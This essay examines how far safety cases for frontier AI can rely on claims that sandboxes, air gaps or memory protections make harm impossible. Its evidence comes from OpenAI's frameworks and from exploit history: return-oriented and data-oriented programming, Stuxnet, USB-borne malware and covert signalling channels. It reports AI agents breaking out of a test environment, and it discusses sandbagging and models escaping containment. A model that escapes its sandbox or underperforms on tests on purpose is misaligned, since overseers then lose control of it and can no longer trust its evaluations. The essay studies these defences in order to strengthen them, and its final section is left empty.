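# How reliable are architectural impossibility arguments in AI safety cases

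## What an impossibility claim is and where AI safety cases use one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Aviation, rail and nuclear engineers have long written them, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) contributes to a recent debate about how the practice should apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced models, works from the definition in the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for a particular use of the system in a particular setting. A system can be "safe enough" and still carry some risk, since *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats the phrase as interchangeable with posing no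 unacceptable risk.

In some safety cases, the developer makes a stronger argument, that the way a system is built makes a harm impossible. For example, the developer may argue that a model without internet access cannot attack anyone's servers, or that a model without tools (functions outside the model, such as a browser or a code runner, that its output can trigger) cannot act at all. An architectural impossibility argument, or impossibility claim, is a claim that a system's structure, rather than its behavior, rules out an event. Such claims are appealing because, if they are true, nobody has to predict what the model will do. Computer security and safety engineering have decades of experience with claims of this type, so their reliability can be judged partly from past cases.

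### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Many safety cases use a scheme called Claims–Arguments–Evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result, and the argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim.

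Suppose a company runs an AI coding assistant inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and wants to show that the assistant cannot send the company's files to outsiders. The company claims that no data can leave the sandbox for the internet. Its evidence is the settings of the firewall, which drops every outgoing connection, and the log of a test in which engineers tried to connect out and failed each time. It argues that data can leave only over a connection that the sandbox opens, that every such connection reaches the firewall, and that the firewall drops them all.

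A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. Safety engineers call these rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters, terms borrowed from epistemology. If one of the company's files turns up on a stranger's server, that rebuts the claim, whatever the log shows. If the engineers ran their test before the last reconfiguration, that undermines the evidence; the claim may still be true, but the test no longer supports it. An undercutting defeater breaks the step from evidence to claim. For example, programs in the sandbox may ask the company's own name server for the address of any website, and the name server forwards unfamiliar names to servers outside. A program can therefore spell out a stolen file, piece by piece, in the names it asks about. Data gets out even though the firewall worked and the engineers tested it honestly, because the argument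 assumed that data needs a connection opened from inside.

The company could close the path by refusing look-ups of unfamiliar names. Or it could keep the path, monitor it for odd traffic, and make a weaker claim about how much data might escape before someone notices. It cannot keep claiming that "no data can leave" while the path stays open, because one working path refutes that claim. A claim that leaks are rare could still be true after a single leak.

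That asymmetry makes the evidence for impossibility claims hard to interpret. Much of it consists of failed attempts to break something, often by a red team, a group that plays the attacker. AISI counts such failures as useful negative evidence, but adds that trusting them takes a positive argument that the search was reliable, for instance that the red team had the skill and incentive to succeed. If the testers never thought of the name server, their failure to find a way through is weak evidence that none exists.

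### Structure, ability and inclination

In this literature, "cannot" can refer to a model's skill or to its surroundings. Lee and colleagues use it in the first sense in their sample claim that "the model cannot perform X harmful capability". An impossibility claim uses it in the second. A model might fail to attack a power grid because it lacks the skill, because its training left it with no inclination to, or because no route leads from the model to the grid. Only the last reason is structural, and it would hold for a skilled and hostile model too.

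Researchers have sorted safety arguments in roughly this way since at least 2024, when *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al.) distinguished arguments from inability, control measures, trustworthiness and deference to credible AI advisers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) uses a shorter list of inability, control and alignment, where a control argument holds that mitigations prevent harm even if the dangerous capability exists. Impossibility claims are mostly a special case of control. Control also includes monitoring, which has to catch the model doing something, while an architectural barrier is supposed to work even if nobody is monitoring the model.

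For several years developers hardly needed impossibility claims. AISI wrote in 2024 that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, so arguments from capability tests were enough. OpenAI likewise explained in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence to deploy them. This argument has been weakening. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, may meet the highest danger threshold it defines for cybersecurity.

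Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is too weak to do harm, the safety case has to rely on what the model is inclined to do or what its surroundings permit. Evidence about inclination is hard to trust because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. The best argument for structural claims, which concern the model's surroundings, is that they avoid this problem. But the skills that defeat an inability argument include those needed to escape containment. How much this matters depends on the structure, because hacking skills directly threaten a software boundary but are much less of a threat to a physical disconnection from the network.

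### Three forms and five conditions

Impossibility claims come in three forms. The first is that nothing outside a part of the system can reach it. The second is that the part cannot reach anything outside itself, which protects everything else from it. The same barrier can support both claims, but one can fail while the other holds, since a connection that lets data out might still block commands from coming in. The third is that whatever passes along a given path cannot act as an instruction. For example, a developer might claim that a model can read a web page but that nothing written there can direct it.

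Each form holds only if five conditions are met: the description matches the system as built, the list of paths is complete, the components behave as specified, the threat model is right, and nothing changes later. The threat model is the stated list of who or what may attack, with what abilities and by which routes. The table applies these conditions to one example of each form. In the table, "agent" means a model that carries out a task through a series of its own actions.

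| What must be true | Nothing can reach this part: a log that an agent must not alter | This part can reach nothing: a sandbox without internet access | What passes cannot act as an instruction: a web page that a model summarizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description matches the system as built | The database in use has the permissions that the diagram shows | The running sandbox has the firewall rules that the diagram shows | The software hands the page over as material to read and never pastes it among the operator's instructions |
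| Every path is on the list | The list includes backups, administrators' accounts and the program that writes the log | The list includes name servers, update servers, shared storage and covert channels (routes that nobody built for communication, such as the timing of shared hardware) | The list includes hidden text, image captions, file names and error messages |
| The components behave as specified | The database refuses malformed requests as well as ordinary ones | The software between the sandbox and its host has no exploitable flaw | Whatever processes the page treats it as data in every case |
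| The threat model is right | No administrator helps the agent, knowingly or not | The program inside cannot find flaws that its keepers missed | Attackers know no wording that the designers failed to consider |
| Nothing changes later | Nobody gives the agent a maintenance account | Nobody opens a connection for a new feature | Nobody lets the summary trigger another program |

Every condition in a column has to hold, so an impossibility claim can be no more probable than its least probable condition. An auditor can check some conditions fairly directly, for instance by comparing the running settings with the diagram. The list of paths is harder to check, because nobody can inspect a path that nobody has thought of. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown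 risks, and tended to work from predefined categories. This finding is only suggestive, because it concerns kinds of risk rather than network routes, but a company that works from a fixed list of dangers may well work from a fixed list of paths.

In one respect, the last condition is the easiest for AI developers to meet, because a sandbox is ordinary software that its owner can freeze, inspect and test by traditional methods. But the threat model also includes whatever runs inside the sandbox. Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases relied on well-specified boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, and that AI systems upset all of this because developers discover a model's capabilities after training and an outside supplier may update the model without the system owner having any say. If a developer puts a more capable model into an unchanged sandbox, a structural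 claim that was true of the old model may be false of the new one.

### The "System Architecture" claim

OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes an explicit impossibility claim. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A malicious user could cause such harm by exploiting the model, or a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, could cause it by itself. For the second risk, OpenAI lists five claims that a developer might establish. Four concern what the model can do unaided, whether it applies human values, whether it follows instructions, and whether people and monitoring systems would catch it in time. The fifth, "System Architecture", is that the model can't take harmful actions because it "lacks access to output channels or mechanisms to persist sufficiently" to carry them out.

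This is the outbound form, that the part can reach nothing, with a limit on duration added. It is less absolute than "can't" suggests, because "sufficiently" leaves room for the model to have some channel and some persistence, as long as they fall short of what the harm requires. Someone has to estimate how much that is. The main text attributes the inability to "system design and restricted permissions"; an appendix has "containerization" in place of "system design". Containers separate programs but usually share the core of one operating system, so a flaw in that core can undo the separation. Permissions are settings that staff can change.

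Claims of the other forms are harder to spot in the document. Under oversight, OpenAI suggests logging all of an agent's actions in "an uneditable database", which implies that nothing can reach the log to alter it. A monitoring argument that relies on that log therefore depends on an impossibility claim. OpenAI treats the question of which text may act as an instruction differently. It places the "instruction hierarchy", a ranking of whose instructions should prevail, under the claim that the model follows instructions consistently. That makes the hierarchy a claim about trained behavior, and using it to assert that "web pages cannot instruct the model" would present a trained tendency as an architectural constraint.

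To support the System Architecture claim, OpenAI proposes limits on internet and other tool access, credentials, system resources, files, and what the model can carry over between sessions. As evidence, it proposes red-team attacks on these protections and "canary evaluations", which test whether the model can get past simpler, easier-to-exploit versions of them. Canary evaluations are sensible because a model that cannot get past the easier versions will probably not get past the real ones, and a model that does gives warning while the real ones still hold. But the structural claim was attractive because it did not depend on the model, and it now rests partly on a measurement of the model's ability. OpenAI itself calls any one-time measurement of capability a lower bound. A model that chose not to get past the easier versions would produce the same result as one that could not, and OpenAI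 names "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than in real conditions, as a risk that still needs research.

The developer also turns to the architecture claim at an awkward time, around when the model has become good at attacking architectures. One trigger for safeguards against a misaligned model is reaching OpenAI's "High" threshold in cybersecurity, which in this case requires them before large-scale internal use. OpenAI defines that threshold partly as the ability to automate the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. In the same entry, it warns that models able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise its ability to track and limit every other risk if they can also act autonomously over long periods.

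Under the framework, the claim might be enough on its own for a given danger. OpenAI requires that one or more of the five claims sufficiently address all "plausible known vectors" of severe harm, so a single claim can cover a vector, and the test does not cover unknown vectors. But the company presents its list as illustrative and says that many of the techniques need further research. It also requires each safeguards report to estimate the risk that remains after the safeguards, which suggests that "can't" does not mean zero risk.

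Such wording has begun to matter outside the companies. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. For example, a developer might argue in good faith that its sandbox could not leak, and it is unclear whether a later leak would be a violation. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against established risk-management practice and found a median of 18 percent and a top score of 34 percent. They suggest that the frameworks are more useful to companies internally than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

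In August 2026, after its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI described network controls designed so that a single compromise does not, by itself, give unauthorized access to the internet or to other internal networks. This is weaker than the 2025 promise but more useful to a reviewer, who can assume that one component has failed and check whether the rest hold.

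### Safety cases as a goal

None of this amounts to a finished safety case, and OpenAI does not claim that it does. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case. For now, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

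OpenAI's guidelines treat structural claims as one safeguard among several. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI wants each safety case to cover alignment training, containment in sandboxes and real-time monitoring. For containment, it asks for continuous red-teaming and several layers of hardening for both the sandbox and the research infrastructure that hosts it. Hardening the infrastructure addresses a common weakness in isolation claims, which is that people check the sandbox but assume its host is secure.

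The procedure around the case is arguably more important. Bu reports that someone other than the case's writers must produce a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and that the training team must respond. This is an organized search for defeaters, but a colleague inside the company carries it out. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready for pausing every affected training run at once if a new finding, such as a fresh security vulnerability, might invalidate the case. This last rule is essential for an impossibility claim, because the discovery of one new path can immediately make the claim false. The rule doesn't protect against a path that the model finds before the staff do. OpenAI's later statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* of November 18, 2026, accordingly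 lists sandboxing alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring as part of defense in depth, which means arranging several safeguards so that one failure does not cause the harm.

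## Computer memory marked as unable to run code

A running program keeps its code and the data it works on, such as a web page or a typed name, in the computer's memory, and both are stored as numbers. For years, attackers exploited this by sending code to a program as data and getting the processor to run it. Operating-system developers and chip makers responded by marking memory so that nothing in a writable area could run. This supported an impossibility claim of the third form, that nothing an attacker sends can act as an instruction to the processor. The claim was true as stated, but attackers could still make programs do almost anything.

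### How injected data ran as code

When one function in a program calls another, the program stores a return address, the place in the code where it should resume afterwards, in a region of memory called the stack. The stack also holds the functions' working data. Suppose a function reserves 100 bytes of the stack for a user's name and copies the name in without checking its length. A 150-byte name would cause a buffer overflow, in which the extra bytes spill into neighboring memory and can replace the return address.

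Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, divides the attacker's job into diverting the program from its normal course and then making it act as the attacker chooses. In the classic attack, one oversized input did both. It contained machine code and a new return address that pointed to that code. When the function finished, the processor jumped to the attacker's code and ran it with all the program's privileges.

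Non-executable memory interferes with the second task. In 1997 a programmer known as Solar Designer wrote a Linux patch that stopped the processor from running anything on the stack. The patch left other data areas executable, mainly because common x86 processors could not forbid execution page by page. AMD and Intel later added that ability, which made it easier to enforce a general rule, called W⊕X ("write xor execute"), that no memory location may be both writable and executable. By 2007, Windows, OpenBSD and a widely known set of Linux patches all had some version of it. An attacker could still send code, but the processor would not run it, wherever in memory it was stored.

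### Reusing the program's own code

In *Non-executable stack patch* (1997), a message to the Linux developers' mailing list, Solar Designer called his patch "by no means a complete solution" and named the best way around it, return-into-libc. Nearly every Unix program loads the standard library, libc, which contains functions that are useful to an attacker, such as those that start other programs. The attacker replaces the return address with the address of one of these functions and places the values it expects beside that address, so the attack works without running any injected code.

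Two months later, in *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)*, Solar Designer published working attacks of this kind and a new patch to stop them. The patch loaded libraries at addresses that contained a zero byte. Most overflows copy text, and the copying stops at a zero byte, so the attacker could no longer write the values that had to follow the address. By the end of January 1998, Rafal Wojtczuk had posted ways around the patch.

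Developers deployed W⊕X anyway because, as Shacham explains, return-into-libc looked much weaker than injected code. It seemed that an attacker could call one library function after another but could not branch, and that the library's maintainers could restrict attacks further by removing the functions attackers found most useful.

Shacham showed that both reasons were wrong. The attack in the 2007 paper, which Shacham named return-oriented programming, uses short pieces of existing code, often two or three instructions long, that end in a return instruction. It calls no functions. A return makes the processor take the next address from the stack and jump to it, so an attacker who controls the stack can write a list of addresses there and make the processor run each piece in turn. The list is data, and every instruction that runs is in memory that W⊕X correctly marks as executable.

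Removing the scraps is hard because compilers, which turn source code into machine code, produce many of them by accident. x86 instructions vary in length and have no spaces between them, so a processor that starts reading one byte late finds different instructions. Shacham compares this to finding "dress" inside "address". A search of one version of the library found thousands of usable sequences. A small selection of them was enough for arithmetic, branching and requests to the operating system, and therefore for any computation the attacker wanted.

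Shacham only conjectured that every large body of x86 code would contain enough scraps. *Return-Oriented Programming*, the journal paper that superseded the 2007 version, left little hope that the problem was limited to x86. It built the attack on SPARC, a very different design that has no accidental instructions because its instructions have a fixed length.

In safety-case terms, this was an undercutting defeater. An engineer who tested W⊕X by injecting code would have correctly found that the processor blocked it every time. But that result supported only the claim that injected code cannot run, which people had taken to mean that an attacker could no longer choose what the program does.

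### Attacks that stay on the program's intended path

Defenders next tried to protect the route a program takes through its own code. Control-flow integrity, the best-known approach, checks jumps as they happen and stops the program if one leads somewhere the original code would not have gone. In principle, this catches attacks that chain together fragments of the program's existing code. Hu, Shinde and colleagues showed in *Data-Oriented Programming* (2016) that attackers can attack a program without any illegitimate jumps.

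The simplest attacks of this sort change a value that the program relies on. For example, one file server briefly takes on administrator privileges, then uses a user ID stored in memory to switch back to the current user's privileges. If an attacker overwrites that ID with zero, the administrator's ID, the server keeps administrator privileges. Researchers had known about such attacks for a decade but mostly thought of them as one-off tricks.

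A toy example shows how an attacker can make a program do new computations without adding any code. Suppose a shop's server handles messages in a loop. For each message, it adds the number in one memory cell, the price, to the number in another, the customer's total. Two further cells record where the price and the total are stored, and an overlong message can overwrite both. An attacker can therefore use each message to add any cell to any other. If cell 5 holds 7 and cell 9 holds 0, three messages that add cell 5 to cell 9 leave 21 in cell 9. The server has multiplied 7 by 3, although its code only adds. If cell 12 holds the customer's access level, a fourth message can raise it, and the server will still have run only its original code.

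To perform arbitrary computation, the attacker needs addition, operations that copy values between cells, a way to branch, and a loop they can keep running. Hu and colleagues get branching by changing which part of the attacker's input the program reads next. They found 7,518 usable operations and 5,052 suitable loops in nine real programs, but only 1,273 of the operations were reachable through known vulnerabilities, so the totals somewhat overstate the danger. Eight of the nine programs contained the operations needed for arbitrary computation, but the team confirmed in only two that such an attack could be assembled.

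The team built three complete attacks, partly by hand, and all three worked against W⊕X combined with a defense that shuffles the locations of code and data. One attack changed the permissions on read-only memory. W⊕X is itself a set of memory permissions, so an attacker who can compute freely inside a program may be able to undo the marking that was supposed to make injected code harmless. In 2021, Jaeger, Asokan and Yao judged in *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks* that defenders had still not adequately addressed the problem.

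### Weird machines

In *Exploit Programming*, Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) describe an attacker as someone who finds an unintended computer, or "weird machine", inside the target and then programs it. This description fits all of these attacks, and hackers had noticed the pattern before most academics did. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the expression to a 2009 talk. A weird machine's instructions are fragments of the target's ordinary behavior, and its program is the input. In the shop example, the loop is the machine and the messages are the program. Bratus and colleagues regard a working attack as a constructive proof that a system can perform a computation people had considered impossible for it.

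Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) formally defines the idea. It begins with the machine the programmer had in mind, which has a definite set of states and moves between them as inputs arrive. The real program imitates that machine on a general-purpose computer, which can be in far more states. Some of the extra states are harmless steps between intended states. The rest are "weird states", which have no meaning in the design. If a bug puts the computer into a weird state, the program keeps applying its normal operations to that state, and whoever supplies the input can steer what the computer does next.

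Designers think of the code and the contents of memory as the program, and of the input as data. Dullien points out that an attacker's view, in which the input is the program and the contents of memory are the data, is mathematically equivalent. W⊕X can restrict which numbers the processor will treat as instructions, but it doesn't limit how much the input can make the existing code do. Prompt injection poses the same problem, because text that a language model reads as data changes what the model does.

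Weird machines make it very hard to argue that an attack is impossible, because nobody designed them and so nobody has listed their states or documented their instructions. Dullien gives several examples of bugs that much of the security community wrongly considered harmless, including random bit flips in faulty memory chips.

Still, Dullien proves that a small program can withstand a surprisingly strong attacker. The program stores up to 5,000 secrets and releases each one only to someone who sends the right password. The attacker may pause it at any moment and flip one bit almost anywhere in memory. Dullien wrote one version that keeps its records in linked lists, where each record stores the location of the next. By flipping a bit in one of those locations, the attacker can make the program misread its records and overwrite another user's password with a predictable number, then use that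 number to get the secret. The other version keeps everything in a plain table and searches it from the top. Flipping a bit in this version helps the attacker no more than 10,000 extra interactions with the program would, and there are about 4.3 billion possible passwords.

The two versions do the same job, and the attacker does not divert the program from its intended path in either, so control-flow integrity would not have distinguished between them. They differ in how they lay out their data. Dullien's result is encouraging, but it covers only a 45-line program and an attacker who can flip a single bit. Proofs exist for much larger software, notably the seL4 operating-system kernel, but most software has no such proof.

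A claim about what input can do may also stop being true. Bratus and colleagues recall the "Good Times" hoax, which warned that merely reading a certain email could wreck a computer. Experts rightly dismissed it, because email was plain text and email programs only displayed it. A few years later, email programs began to handle messages with active content, and the warning became ordinary security advice.

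### What the protection was worth

Non-executable memory still ended the easiest form of attack, in which the attacker supplied ready-made code and needed to know little about what else was in the target's memory. Return-into-libc required the attacker to know the exact version of the library, and a wrong guess usually crashed the program. Solar Designer gave the example of a malicious web page that crashes a visitor's browser, after which the visitor may well not return. In a February 1998 reply to Wojtczuk, Solar Designer also wrote that the new attacks took longer to adapt to each system, so administrators had more chance to notice them and fewer would succeed. The reply concludes that attackers can bypass the patch, but that it is still worth using and people should fix known overflows anyway.

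Dullien is more skeptical about how long such benefits last. A defense that blocks one technique makes attackers do extra work, but possibly only once, since an attacker who finds a workaround can reuse it against the same target. This seems right for professionals who attack the same software year after year. It applies less to amateurs, at least until someone packages the workaround for them.

Later hardware defenses addressed other parts of the attack. In 2018 Apple began shipping chips with pointer authentication, which attaches a cryptographic signature to addresses so that the processor can detect forged ones. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, the original implementation leaked timing differences that could have helped an attacker find a valid signature. *CISA adds Apple CVE-2024-27834 to KEV* (RodHat, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the US cybersecurity agency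 CISA had listed a pointer-authentication bypass as exploited in practice, two and a half years after Apple fixed it. The bypass is useful only to an attacker who can already read and write memory, so it is one step in a longer attack.

Memory tagging acts earlier, when the overflow happens. The system gives each block of memory a secret tag, and the hardware allows only requests that carry the matching tag. Neighboring blocks have different tags, so data that spills from one into the next triggers a crash. Arm, which designs the processor architecture, published the scheme in 2019. Apple judged it too weak as a real-time defense, in part because the hardware did not check access to untagged memory, and worked with Arm on a revision that came out in 2022. Apple introduced its full system, Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), with the iPhone 17 in 2025 and also includes it in computers with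 M5 or later chips.

Apple's own attack team spent five years trying to break MIE. The team tried to rebuild attack chains that spyware makers had used against iPhones, substituting new bugs where MIE had blocked the old ones, but could not restore any chain. This is fairly strong evidence, although it comes from the manufacturer. Apple did not claim that MIE is impossible to break. The company wrote that there is "no such thing as perfect security" and acknowledged that some bugs survive, such as overflows that stay within a single block of memory.

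The first public attack to succeed against the macOS kernel, the core of the operating system, with MIE switched on came in May 2026. The security company Calif found the bugs on April 25 and had a working attack by May 1. The attack gives an ordinary user of a Mac full control of the machine. It is data-only, a type of attack that Hu and colleagues had described ten years earlier. Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, helped find the bugs and develop the attack, though Calif says that getting past MIE still took human expertise. Apple had fixed the bugs by July, and by then Calif had reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple since March (Dang, 2026, *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*).

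The attacker could already run programs on the Mac, which made this much easier than breaking into a stranger's phone, so the attack doesn't refute Apple's results for the iPhone. It does suggest that estimates of the resources an attack requires can go out of date quickly. Apple tested MIE mostly against the methods of spyware companies that spend millions of dollars on an attack. Eight months after the launch, a small team with an AI model needed less than a week for the Mac attack.

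## Industrial networks said to be cut off from the internet

Power stations, waterworks and factories run on industrial control systems, in which small computers called controllers read sensors and operate valves, pumps and motors. Much of this equipment is old and has few defenses of its own. An operator may say that outsiders cannot attack the control system because it has an air gap, meaning that no network connection links it to the outside. This is an impossibility claim of the inbound form. It looks sturdier than a rule about computer memory because an attacker cannot send data over a cable that does not exist.

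The claim that an industrial network is cut off from the internet has failed in two ways. Many sites turned out to have a connection, while at others the network was isolated but people carried malware in by hand. An engineer who traces every cable will find a forgotten connection but won't learn what staff bring into the site.

### Gaps that did not exist

The best evidence of missing air gaps comes from Sean McGurk, who directed the US Department of Homeland Security's center for coordinating responses to cyberattacks. On May 25, 2011, he told a House subcommittee that the department had carried out "hundreds" of vulnerability assessments at private companies. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Cybersecurity* (2011), the assessors had never found the operations network, which runs the plant, separate from the enterprise network, which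 handles office work. On average they found 11 direct connections between the two, and in extreme cases up to 250.

The sites were not a random sample. The assessments were voluntary, and the department also sent teams to companies that had found an intruder, so a company with a well-kept gap had less reason to call. If "hundreds" means 200, a random sample would have had only about a one in twenty chance of including no truly separated site, even if just 1.5 percent of all sites were truly separated. McGurk also measured separation from the office network, not from the internet. An office network usually has an internet connection, so each link gives an attacker a route in two steps, though the second step may be well guarded. McGurk did not tell the subcommittee how many of these companies had believed they had an air gap, and some of the links were presumably deliberate, since managers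 like to see production figures at their desks.

Even with those reservations, the testimony is damaging, because isolation often has to make up for missing protection. McGurk said some control systems are 10, 20 or 30 years old and cannot take new security software, so their owners must enclose them in a secure environment or find another way to reduce the risk. In a 2007 experiment called Aurora, the department showed that an attacker could use a machine's digital protective circuits to destroy large rotating equipment.

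The department was already routing federal agencies' many internet connections through a smaller number of access points, where it could monitor them. Under this approach, the owner claims to know and watch every connection, which is less absolute than claiming there are none and easier to check. AI developers who misconfigured their test environments have since had the same problem as the companies McGurk described.

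### How Stuxnet reached Natanz

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of an attack that crossed a real air gap. Its likely target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, state that the control systems there had no internet connection, so the malware must have arrived on a removable drive. Outsiders have seen little of the plant's control equipment, but the malware's design supports this account. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis of the code by the security company Symantec, describes malware that spreads through an office network and then uses removable drives for the "final hop" to a computer with no connection to outside networks.

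The air gap did prevent anyone abroad from logging in to the plant, watching the results or correcting a mistake. The attackers therefore had to put all the sabotage code into the malware in advance, which required detailed knowledge of the plant. Langner (2013) argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that they must also have rehearsed on a working set of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas. Once the malware was inside, they could not call off the attack.

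Ordinary engineering work still crossed the gap. Industrial controllers have no screen or keyboard, so an engineer writes the program on a Windows computer, often a laptop, and then connects it to the controller. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, an early version of the malware hid in the project files that engineers exchange. When someone plugged a removable drive into an infected computer, the malware infected the project files on that drive too, and opening one of them on another computer infected that computer. The later version could run automatically from a USB stick because of a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files.

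Langner thinks that the attackers avoided the plant's defenses by infecting its contractors, who had weaker security and were authorized to connect their laptops to the plant's most critical systems. The malware kept a log of each computer it infected, and Symantec used the logs to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. Every infection began outside the plant, as Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) reported, although early press accounts said the malware had escaped from Natanz through a programming error. How the malware got into the five organizations is less clear. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Patient Zero Attack Targets Revealed* reports that researchers doubted USB sticks were responsible, and in one case the attackers finished a version of the code only 12 hours before its first infection.

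The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant gave a different account of who carried the malware in. It reported that a Dutch engineer, recruited by Dutch intelligence in 2005, installed equipment containing the malware at Natanz in 2007 (summarized in Aksunger (2024), *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran*). Each account could be true of a different version of the malware. Langner believes that someone had to install the early version by hand, and that the attackers added self-copying later because they had lost access to trusted staff. The difference matters for a safety case because screening employees might stop a saboteur but would not stop an honest contractor with an infected laptop.

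The physical damage is hard to establish. The later version of Stuxnet sped the centrifuges up by about a third for 15 minutes and then, about a month later, slowed them almost to a standstill. Albright and colleagues calculated from inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. Up to 10 percent of these machines normally broke each year, so this was roughly a year's breakage in a much shorter time. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but bad manufacturing could also explain the breakage. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months.

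The same institute later concluded, in an assessment quoted by the Iran Times, that the malware slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the buildup of enriched uranium. Langner estimates that the malware set the nuclear program back two years and argues that the attackers deliberately limited the damage to avoid discovery. If that is right, the air gap did little to limit the damage.

### USB drives as the usual way in

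Stuxnet had an unusual purpose, but it reached its target by a common route. The security company ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 publicly known malware frameworks (sets of components that work together) built to attack air-gapped networks, and found that every one used USB drives to cross the gap. All were built for spying, and at least one could also carry out sabotage.

In the most common arrangement, the attacker first infects a computer with an internet connection, for example through an email attachment. The malware waits until someone plugs in a USB drive and copies itself onto it. When that person uses the drive in an isolated machine, the malware runs there, collects files and hides them on the drive. When the drive is plugged back into the first computer, the malware sends the files out over the internet. In a few cases the attackers used no connected computer and apparently had someone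 on site carry the drive.

About half of the frameworks could only bring data out. Their operators could not send new commands to the isolated machine, so the malware did only what they had programmed at the start. Most of the others accepted only a small set of commands. The air gap therefore still limited the attackers after they had crossed it.

More than three-quarters of the frameworks used malicious shortcut files or the Windows feature that starts programs from a newly inserted drive. Microsoft had patched more than ten critical flaws in its handling of shortcuts over the previous decade, but an isolated computer gets a patch only if somebody brings it in, quite possibly on a USB drive. Allowing drives for updates keeps open the path that all 17 frameworks used, but banning them may leave a plant running old software.

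A case from Japan shows how little this has changed. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reported that infected USB sticks had been used on a closed army network for nearly a year. The army acquired eight sticks during earthquake relief work in March 2024, and six of them carried malware that experts had previously linked to a Chinese hacking group. More than 50 computers had been connected to the sticks, and nearly half of those handled classified data such as unit movements. The infection was discovered after a soldier noticed in February 2025 that a computer was running slowly.

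The army's rules required staff to scan external drives on receipt and during use. 三村 (2026) reports in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* that the army's own inquiry found a member of the force had brought in the USB sticks outside official procurement, and nobody had scanned them for viruses before use. Investigators could not trace where the sticks came from, so it is unclear whether anyone was targeting the army. The network was isolated as its designers intended, but keeping malware out depended on people remembering to follow a rule. The claim that malware could not get in was therefore a claim about behavior, even if the diagram showed an air gap.

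### Signals by sound, heat and radio

Researchers have also shown that a computer can leak data across an air gap without anyone carrying anything. A program might alternate between running the processor hard and letting it rest, so that the machine's heat, fan noise or radio emissions switch between two levels that stand for 0 and 1. A nearby phone or computer then records the pattern. Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University has demonstrated many such methods. One of the newest, reported in October 2026, is SPECTER, which sends data through a PC's USB power controls, for instance by changing how a phone charges (Ahmed (2026), in *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*).

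Like the other methods for sending data out, SPECTER works only on a PC that an attacker has already compromised. These methods refute the claim that nothing can leave an isolated machine, but they do not show how malware gets onto it. Many are also slow, so they could expose a password far sooner than a large AI model's weights. At a hypothetical one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would take about four minutes to send, a one-megabyte document about three months, and a terabyte, the scale of a very large model's weights, about 250,000 years.

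ESET found no publicly documented attack that had used these signals and advised defenders to deal with USB drives first. That advice seems right for a power station, where keeping malware out also prevents the signaling. But the evidence is limited because security companies find new malware largely through reports from their products on customers' machines, and isolated machines send none. An attack using sound or radio might also be harder to find than one that left files on a USB drive.

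The argument also changes when a developer puts an AI model behind an air gap because it may be misaligned. Signaling across the gap requires hostile software inside, and the model itself may be that software. It may still be unable to signal, either because it has no control over the hardware or because no receiver is within range. A full air gap does rule out timing channels between programs on a shared processor, since the two sides share no hardware.

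### What an air gap is worth

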